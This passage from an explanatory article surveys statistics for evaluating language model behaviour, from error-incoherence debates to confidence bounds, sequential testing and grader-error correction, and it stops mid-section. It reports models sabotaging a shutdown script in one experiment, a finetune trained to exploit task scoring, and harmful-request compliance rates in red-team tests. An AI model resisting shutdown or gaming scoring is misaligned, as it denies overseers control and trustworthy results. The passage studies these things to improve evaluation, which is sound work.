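Error-incoherence is 0 when the model makes the same errors every time and 1 when all of its error comes from variation between runs. For a single test of this kind, the ratio simplifies to the pass rate, *q*. A test the agent passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one it passes in 3 of 30 has 0.1, although the variance is 0.09 for both.

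For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error, and the average prediction is a geometric mean. The researchers also tried other versions of the split and report similar patterns.

Their tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and a set of questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and ran each prompt three times, so the variance there includes some variation between prompts as well as sampling noise.

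The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more before answering. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question that were longer and shorter than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence.

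*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the second comparison. A short argument may justify only one or two of a question's options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for more. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Another result in the hot mess paper counts against the idea that longer reasoning by itself makes errors less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may partly be a sign that a particular run has got into difficulty.

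The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. Gemma 3 was similar on MMLU, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function. As size increased among these models, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose.

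They also include a survey of 15 people. Some ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The survey measures people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about how models behave.

### Disputes over what error-incoherence measures

According to the paper's abstract, advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is ineffective or confused. But by the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that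 always gives the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent.

In the comments on that post, one of the paper's researchers accepts that the word caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the result on length their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defends the measure, saying that it describes the make-up of the errors and was never supposed to track how many there are. In his view, RobertM's hypothetical model would be in a much better position than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

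Graham and colleagues raise a more technical problem. On multiple-choice questions where each run gives a single letter, they show that the ratio for one question is approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is the correct one, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model slips. A model that answers correctly in 8 runs out of 9 therefore gets the maximum score of 1. One that gives the same wrong answer in 8 runs out of 9, and the correct answer in the ninth, gets 0.125.

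This can make error-incoherence rise as models improve. For example, a small model might repeat the same wrong answer in every run on each of 40 questions out of 100, and answer each of the other 60 correctly in 80% of runs. A larger model might repeat a wrong answer on only 5 questions and answer each of the other 95 correctly in 90% of runs. The average share of runs that depart from the model's usual answer falls from 12% to 9.5%, but error-incoherence rises from 12/52, or about 0.23, to 9.5/14.5, or about 0.66, because the larger model has eliminated most of the consistent errors.

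Graham and colleagues found the same divergence in the original data. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of the three model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They also applied four other measures, including how often two runs on the same question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA.

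Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to this objection as of early October 2026. Sohl-Dickstein's earlier defence partly answers it, since a measure of what errors look like can reasonably give a high score to a model whose few errors are all slips. But on that reading, the results on size can't show that larger models behave less consistently, and the other measures suggest the opposite. The result on length is affected less by this problem. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, which would tend to lower the ratio, and accuracy hardly changed in the comparison within questions.

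In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but rejects the advice to focus on preventing accidents. Measuring error-incoherence requires a known correct answer, and much of the work that organisations give to AI has none. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit too. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but could not split the error.

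### Ambiguity, indifference and contradiction

A model can have a stable disposition and still vary between runs. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses each move a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other pattern. A commenter on RobertM's post makes this point about optimal players in general. Such a player's strategy is stable, but an observer can only see it over many games.

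Graham and colleagues add two more ordinary causes. The first is ambiguity. They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which reasoning models were told to allow themselves to be shut down while working through a series of problems. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the resistance largely disappeared. The models had probably interpreted the unclear instructions differently in different runs. More runs on the original prompt would have given a more precise rate of sabotage without revealing the cause.

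The second cause is indifference. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and found that a model picks a given country with a certain probability. A model with no preference still has to name a country, so a mere association with the country's name may decide the answer. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

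Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes as far as possible by writing 175 short questions that have one natural reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. In one question, the user has had four beers in two hours and asks whether it is fine to drive home. Others ask which tools the model has, or what it would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. The model can reason first and answer in its own words. If it declines or calls the question unclear every time, that counts as one consistent position.

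They ran each model 20 times per question. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups, so that answers went into different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the score for the question is the Shannon entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy score *H* is measured in nats. It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and ln 20, or about 3.0, if no two are. The effective number of positions is *e<sup>H</sup>*, the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy.

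Suppose 16 answers tell the user not to drive and 4 say it is fine. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$H = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.179 + 0.322 = 0.50$$

and *e*<sup>0.50</sup> is about 1.65 effective positions. An even split would give 0.69 nats and exactly 2 positions. The score would be the same if the 16 answers had encouraged the user to drive, and a model that always encouraged drunk driving would score a perfect 0. Entropy over positions measures how stable the advice is, and a separate grader has to check whether it is any good.

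The 16 commercial models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged about 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions got the same position in all 20 runs.

The researchers compared these with narrow finetunes, which are models trained further on one specific kind of example. Safety researchers often use them as stand-ins for dangerous AI. All the finetunes tested were based on GPT-4.1, and their average scores were 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. The one trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 runs, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

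Such instability matters for claims about what a finetune "is" or "wants". Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained on harmless facts matching Hitler's biography adopted a Hitler persona. When Graham and colleagues asked the model "Who are you?", it often answered as Hitler, but it was just as likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" The second result casts doubt on the persona explanation, which any number of runs on the first question would have supported.

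*Narrow finetuning is different* points out that narrow training leaves most of a model's behaviour unspecified, which may explain the instability. The researchers tried several remedies. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples lowered the scores of three finetunes by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but they remained well above those of the commercial models. For two finetunes trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought the scores back to normal. This is a claim about a training recipe, but Graham and colleagues caution that they could run only a few trials.

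Loss of ability may explain some of the contradictions. Accuracy on school maths problems dropped by 16 percentage points in the insecure-code model and by 20 in another highly inconsistent finetune, which was trained to exploit the way tasks are scored. But most of the other finetunes lost no accuracy and still contradicted themselves more often than the commercial models, so loss of ability can't explain all the contradictions.

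The choice of questions may also favour the commercial models. Graham and colleagues decided themselves which answers were clear-cut, and they acknowledge that companies often train their models to respond in a particular way on these topics. The low scores show only that commercial models seldom contradict themselves on questions of this kind.

In a smaller test, the researchers asked 20 mostly factual questions under three framings each, such as with a tip, with a threat or with neither. When a model's answers varied noticeably, they varied much more between runs under the same framing than between framings. An evaluator who had asked each question once per framing could easily have mistaken this random variation for an effect of the framing.

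Some researchers doubt that contradictory answers need to be explained by one underlying self. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic, who compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. Anthropic's experiments suggest that Claude uses separate mechanisms for the fact that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Even so, the commercial models' low scores mean that one can often predict the position a model will take in its next run on a clear question. This stability is enough for many practical purposes, whether or not the model has a self.

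### Positions that 20 runs miss

Graham and colleagues note that 20 runs per question can miss rare contradictions. If a model takes a contradictory position in 5% of its answers to a question, the chance that none of the 20 runs shows it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. For a position that appears in 1% of answers, the chance is about 82%. The judge would probably catch a contradiction that did appear, because in artificial sets it always found the one answer in 20 that took a different position.

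Entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average. With a true split of 95% to 5%, the entropy is 0.20 nats, but estimates from samples of 20 would average about 0.17. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that their estimates of bias and variance settled down at around 30 runs when averaged over all questions, but not necessarily for individual questions.

Using 175 questions helps detect widespread contradictions. If a model contradicted itself in 5% of its answers to every question, only about 36% of the questions would show a single position, far below the 71% to 94% that the researchers observed. A model could still contradict itself on every question at a lower rate. At 1%, about 82% of the questions would show a single position, which is within the observed range. Even the model with 94% could be contradicting itself in about 0.3% of its answers to every question.

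## How many samples it takes to estimate one behaviour on one prompt

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how common the behaviour is and what the evaluator wants to claim. A hundred runs give a fair estimate of a rate near 20%, but can easily miss a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. Evaluators can calculate the number needed for a single prompt before the first run. The results apply only to that prompt, because rates on other prompts may be quite different.

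### The chance of seeing the behaviour

Suppose a bank repeatedly tests its chatbot with one prompt, in which a caller asks for another customer's balance, and grades each run 1 if the chatbot discloses the balance and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of a grade is the expectation of its square minus the square of its expectation. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, a per-prompt rate of *p* gives a variance of *p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>, or *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent runs add up, and averaging *n* grades divides their sum by *n*<sup>2</sup>, so the variance of the average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error used earlier. With a rate of 1% and 100 runs, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself.

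The formula requires independent runs that all have the same *p*. If the server returns a stored answer, or the agent remembers earlier runs, or the test script reuses its random seed, 100 outputs can give much less information than 100 independent ones. The same problem arises with human testers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends 100 attack prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, the expert would have to start again with nothing carried over.

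Independence also gives the chance of seeing the behaviour at all. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

$$P(\text{at least one event}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the model makes a disclosure with probability *p* = 1% on each run, a test of *n* = 100 independent runs has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Such tests contain one disclosure on average, but 37% contain none and 26% contain two or more. The evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

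### What a clean test rules out

If all 100 runs are clean, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The evaluator can calculate how high the rate would have to be for a clean result to have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *p* gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 100 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a testing protocol for AI evaluation, gives an exact bound of 13.9% for 20 components with no false positives, where the rule would give 15%.

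This is a 95% confidence bound, which means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The probability that the rate is below 3% also depends on which rates were plausible before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% for each end and has an upper limit of 3.6% for 100 clean runs.

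To exclude a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 runs in which the behaviour never appears. Excluding 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs, and excluding 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The same numbers of runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if it occurs at those rates, because both calculations use the same equation.

A test of 299 runs can fail to exclude a rate of 1% even when the true rate is lower. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 runs is only 22%. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate has to be about 0.07% or lower. The evaluator can instead plan a larger test that allows some failures. A test of 473 runs excludes a rate of 1% if it has at most one failure, and a test of 628 runs does so if it has at most two.

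Kaur also asks how strongly a clean test should favour one possible failure rate over another. The answer depends on how probable the result is at each rate. A clean result in 520 runs is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A single failure in 520 runs still favours 0.5% over 1%, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. It also favours 0.1% over 0.05%, but only by 1.5 to 1.

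Readers need the number of failures and the number of trials to do any of these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found exact counts of both for only one harm rate.

### Confidence intervals for small counts

When some runs do show the behaviour, the most familiar 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends it because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For 20 disclosures in 100 runs, the interval is 12.2% to 27.8%.

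This interval can be badly wrong when there are few disclosures. If there are none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval goes from 0% to 0%. With one to three disclosures in 100 runs, the lower limit is negative. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of 100-run tests will have no disclosures, and the interval will miss the true rate in all of them. It will also miss in a few tests with many disclosures, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

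The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, avoids the normal approximation. For three disclosures in 100 runs, the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer disclosures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The result is 0.6% to 8.5%. In general, for *k* events in *n* runs and an error probability of α, the limits are

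$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\ \ B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)\right]$$

where *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has probability *q*. A beta distribution is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. If *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero, and if *k* equals *n*, the upper limit is 1. Scholten and colleagues used the one-sided version, *B*(1 − α; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*), for the upper bounds in their Harry Potter test. With no events, it reduces to 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>, the formula behind the rule of three.

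*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, shows how wide these intervals are in practice. Human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases with Claude, which gives an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. Across all models they found 13 in 360, which gives an interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. With four times as many cases, the interval was about half as wide, as expected from the square root in the standard error.

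Two alternatives are popular. The Wilson interval includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, calculating the standard error from that rate instead of the estimate. A Bayesian interval starts with a distribution over possible rates and updates it with the results.

| Events in 100 runs | Normal | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
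| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 12.7% to 29.2% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 13.4% to 28.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 small tests, with 3 to 100 questions each and true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, also did poorly. For example, if every result is zero, every new sample is all zeros. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are about as easy to compute, and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide.

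Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than this may suggest. Miller requires a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works with thousands of data points and say they don't mean to set a fixed cut-off. Neither paper's rule of thumb quite suits rare behaviours, where the number of events matters more than the number of runs. With 137 correct answers out of 164, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, so the choice hardly matters. But with 10,000 runs and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the normal interval again contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

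Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide because they guarantee at least 95% coverage at every possible rate. Wilson intervals achieve about 95% coverage on average, but fall short at some rates. At a true rate of 0.17%, a Wilson interval from 100 runs contains the true rate only 84% of the time. It misses when at least one run shows the behaviour, because the whole interval then lies above the true rate and overstates the risk. Either method is reasonable for a safety test where the evaluator mainly needs an upper limit.

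### Bayesian estimates of a rate

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use the Bayesian method for repeated runs on individual prompts. They describe their initial uncertainty about a prompt's rate with a beta distribution, the prior. If the prior has parameters *a* and *b*, and *k* of *n* runs show the behaviour, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

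$$\text{Beta}(a+k,\ b+n-k)$$

With *a* = *b* = 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After 100 clean runs, the posterior puts a 95% probability on a rate below 2.9%, which is almost the same as the confidence bound. Unlike that bound, this is a probability for the rate itself, provided the evaluator accepts the prior.

The prior has a large effect when the sample contains no events. Longjohn and colleagues use *a* = *b* = 0.5 in a test of refusals because they expect a model to refuse a given request nearly always or nearly never. With this prior, the 95% bound after 100 clean runs falls from 2.9% to about 1.9%, so an evaluator who reports such a bound should also report the prior.

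In that test, they gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests, and it refused 98 of them with greedy decoding. They also sampled 50 answers per request at temperature 1, with top-p truncation at 0.9, and estimated for how many requests the probability of refusal was above 95%. The most probable number was 94. The posterior for the lowest refusal probability also indicated that, for at least one request, the model almost never refused.

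With ten answers per request, the estimated number was lower, largely because ten answers are too few to establish such a high refusal rate. Under the prior used, ten refusals out of ten give only a 70% probability that the true refusal rate is above 95%, while 50 out of 50 give 98%. Usefully, the method classifies a request with too few runs as uncertain instead of counting it as safe.

### Choosing the number of runs

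The table gives the number of runs needed for several goals at different rates. The last two rows are rounded and rely on the normal approximation.

| Goal | Rate 50% | Rate 10% | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: see the behaviour at least once with 95% probability | 5 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Bound: exclude a rate this high after no events | 5 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
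| Bound: exclude a rate this high after at most one event | 8 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| Estimate to within 1 percentage point | 9,600 | 3,500 | 380 | – | – |
| Estimate to within 20% of the rate itself | 96 | 860 | 9,500 | 96,000 | 960,000 |

Estimating a rate *p* to within an absolute margin *m* at 95% confidence takes 1.96<sup>2</sup> *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*<sup>2</sup> runs. This number is largest when the rate is 50%, so an evaluator with no idea of the rate can use the table's 50% column. A margin of 5 points then takes 385 runs, and one of 10 points takes 97. An absolute margin is not informative enough for rare behaviours. An error of 1 point is small when the rate is 50%, but it makes it impossible to tell 0.01% from 0.5%, which is why the table has dashes.

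For a relative margin *r*, such as 20% of the rate, the required number is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p}$$

The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*. In the three right-hand columns, the evaluator needs about 96 occurrences of the behaviour, whatever its rate. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes nearly a million samples, unless the evaluator uses a method designed for rare events.

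Many evaluations use far fewer samples. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, sampled 30 answers to each question to study how much answers change when the context changes. Thirty samples give a standard error of at most 9 points, which may be enough to detect large changes, but if a behaviour appears in none of the 30, its rate could still be as high as 9.5%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests with 100 runs per configuration on fixed prompts. All the models had failures, and three or fewer runs can't guarantee failure-free behaviour, according to the paper. By the exact bound, the failure rate could be as high as 63% even if none of three runs fails.

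### Twenty runs as the ground truth

In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025, Larsen (2026) tried to measure how many runs a safety test needs. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

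For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% when using the majority label from three runs, and to 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt for 95% reliability when pooling temperatures, and more for decisions about deployment.

Larsen calls the majority label of the 20 runs the ground truth, but it is an estimate from a small sample. If a model refuses a request in 60% of runs and complies in the rest, a set of 20 new runs will lack a majority of refusals about 24% of the time. Larsen also drew the smaller samples from the same 20 runs, which makes agreement look better than it would with new runs. As Larsen acknowledges, agreement at 20 runs is 100% by construction.

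The 20 runs also mix four temperatures, and therefore four policies, while a product normally uses one. Larsen reports separate results for each temperature. A single run matched the majority label 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1, but that majority label was based on only five runs.

For safety, the rate usually matters more than the majority label. If a model complies in two runs out of 20 and refuses in the rest, its majority label is refusal, but a user who asks repeatedly will probably get the harmful answer before long. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a compliance rate of up to 13.9%. Three runs are often enough to predict the majority label of 20, but they reveal very little about a low rate of compliance.

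The sample size also affects Larsen's estimate of how easily an attacker could succeed. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts was two. A request with a true compliance rate of 1% has an 18% chance of producing a compliant answer in 20 runs. If it does, its estimated rate is at least 5%. The median therefore either leaves out requests with low compliance rates or treats them as easier to exploit than they are.

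### Scores between 0 and 1

Scholten and colleagues also provide an upper bound for graded scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals. If *X* is the score of one run and *x* is any threshold, they take the observed share of runs with a score above *x* and add a margin:

$$P(X > x)\ \leq\ \frac{\text{number of runs with a score above } x}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The bound comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how much the observed distribution can differ from the true one. It holds for a distribution of any shape and, with probability at least 1 − α, for all thresholds at once. An evaluator can therefore choose a threshold after looking at the scores.

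This flexibility requires many more runs when the event is rare. With α = 0.05 and 100 runs, the margin is 12.2 percentage points. If none of the 100 answers reveals more than half of the secret, the upper bound on the chance of such an answer is 12.2%, compared with 2.95% for the binary bound. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 15,000 runs without such an answer, instead of 299. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 150 million, instead of 30,000.

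The difference arises because the margin shrinks only with the square root of *n* and is the same for common and rare events. The standard error of a rate is much smaller near 0 than near 50%, and the binary bound accounts for this. Scholten and colleagues also use bounds of the same kind for the average score and its standard deviation. At 100 runs and 95% confidence, their upper limit for the average is at least 13.6 points above the observed average.

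An evaluator who cares about a particular threshold should therefore choose it in advance, convert each score to 0 or 1, and use the binary bound. This also works for several thresholds. With ten thresholds and an error probability of 0.5% for each, the total error probability is at most 5%, and the bound after 100 clean runs is 5.2%, still less than half of 12.2%.

### Stopping a test early

The intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, notes that researchers often look at results after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and then decide whether to continue. Ordinary intervals don't account for this way of deciding when to stop.

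Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a failure rate is below 1%, when the true rate is exactly 1%. A test that requires no failures in 299 runs will wrongly succeed about 5% of the time. If one failure appears, the evaluator may be tempted to continue to 473 runs and claim success if there are no more. A test planned from the start to allow one failure in 473 runs would also wrongly succeed about 5% of the time, but using it as a second chance raises the overall probability of wrongly succeeding to 7.6%. If the evaluator is also willing to continue to 628 runs and accept two failures, the probability rises to 9.3%.

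Stopping at the first failure biases the estimate upward. If an evaluator runs a prompt until the first failure, at run *N*, and reports a failure rate of 1/*N*, the estimate averages about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. Early failures give very high estimates, and late ones don't lower the average enough to compensate.

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many times to look at the data. An evaluator who plans up to three looks can divide a 5% error probability equally among them. Excluding a rate of 1% at the first look then requires 408 clean runs instead of 299.

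Confidence sequences go further and let the evaluator check the results after every run. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, an ordinary 95% interval has guaranteed coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can then stop at any time, for any reason, and still rely on the latest interval.

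*Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a simple construction, which divides a total error probability δ among all possible sample sizes. After *n* runs, the interval is the estimate plus or minus

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The values of δ<sub>*n*</sub> add up to δ, so the chance of ever missing the true value is at most δ. At 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 26 points. The same bound for a fixed sample size gives a margin of 14 points, so being able to stop at any time nearly doubles the width. More complex methods give narrower intervals.

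*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to keep sampling answers to one prompt until the interval lies entirely below or above a tolerated error rate. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when the true rate is far from the tolerated one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise aims for guarantees that hold throughout an evaluation.

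With a fixed prior, a Bayesian posterior depends only on the results, not on why the evaluator stopped sampling. But Bayesian intervals don't guarantee 95% coverage at every true rate when the evaluator stops at a favourable moment, so the stopping rule still matters to anyone who needs that guarantee.

### Correcting for grader errors

All these calculations estimate how often the grader flags a run, which differs from the true rate if the grader makes mistakes. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags, and specificity, *c*, is the share of runs without the behaviour that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the flagged rate *f* and the true rate *p*:

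$$f = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader flags 90% of the runs that show the behaviour and 1% of clean runs. Out of 100,000 runs, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 that show the behaviour and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The flagged rate is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are correct.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

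$$\hat{p} = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the estimate is noisy because it depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. With 10,000 runs, its standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate, even if the evaluator knows the grader's accuracy exactly.

Evaluators estimate that accuracy by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method of choosing the calibration set to narrow that interval. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is small. For a grader with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 60%,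 the denominator is 0.15, and the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost seven.

For rare behaviours, the main difficulty is the grader's false-positive rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On the calibration set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The paper's corrected results account for the uncertainty in both rates. Three errors in 94 pairs give an exact interval for the false-positive rate of about 0.7% to 9.0%. A calibration set of this size can help correct the estimate for a behaviour that occurs in 30% of samples, but not for one that occurs in 0.1%. The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the calibration set and the real data.

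A grader can also miss most of the real cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, a judge model recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flagged rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If such data show that the grader flags at least a fraction *s* of real cases, the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(*ns*). If *s* is 20%, 1,000 runs without a flag are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, instead of 0.3%.

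Two graders can also label the same answer differently, and a single grader can give different labels to identical answers. In Larsen's study, two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times to 154 requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the copies inconsistently for 9 of them. It did so for only 1 of the 643 requests where Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer five times. Some of a model's apparent instability can therefore come from the grader, and the amount can vary from model to model.

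When flags are rare, the most reliable way to remove false positives is to have people check every flag. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs produce about 109 flags, and the reviewers would confirm about 9. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 10 real cases, or 0.1%. The exact interval for 9 events in 10,000 runs, corrected in the same way, is about 0.05% to 0.19%. The evaluator still has to measure the sensitivity on a separate set of runs in which people have already found the behaviour.

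## Dividing samples between prompts and repetitions

With 6,000 runs, an evaluator could run 6,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts 60 times each. If the prompts are a random sample of the kind the evaluator cares about, both plans give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The second estimate is usually much less precise, by an amount that depends on how much the rate varies from prompt to prompt.

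### Question noise and sampling noise

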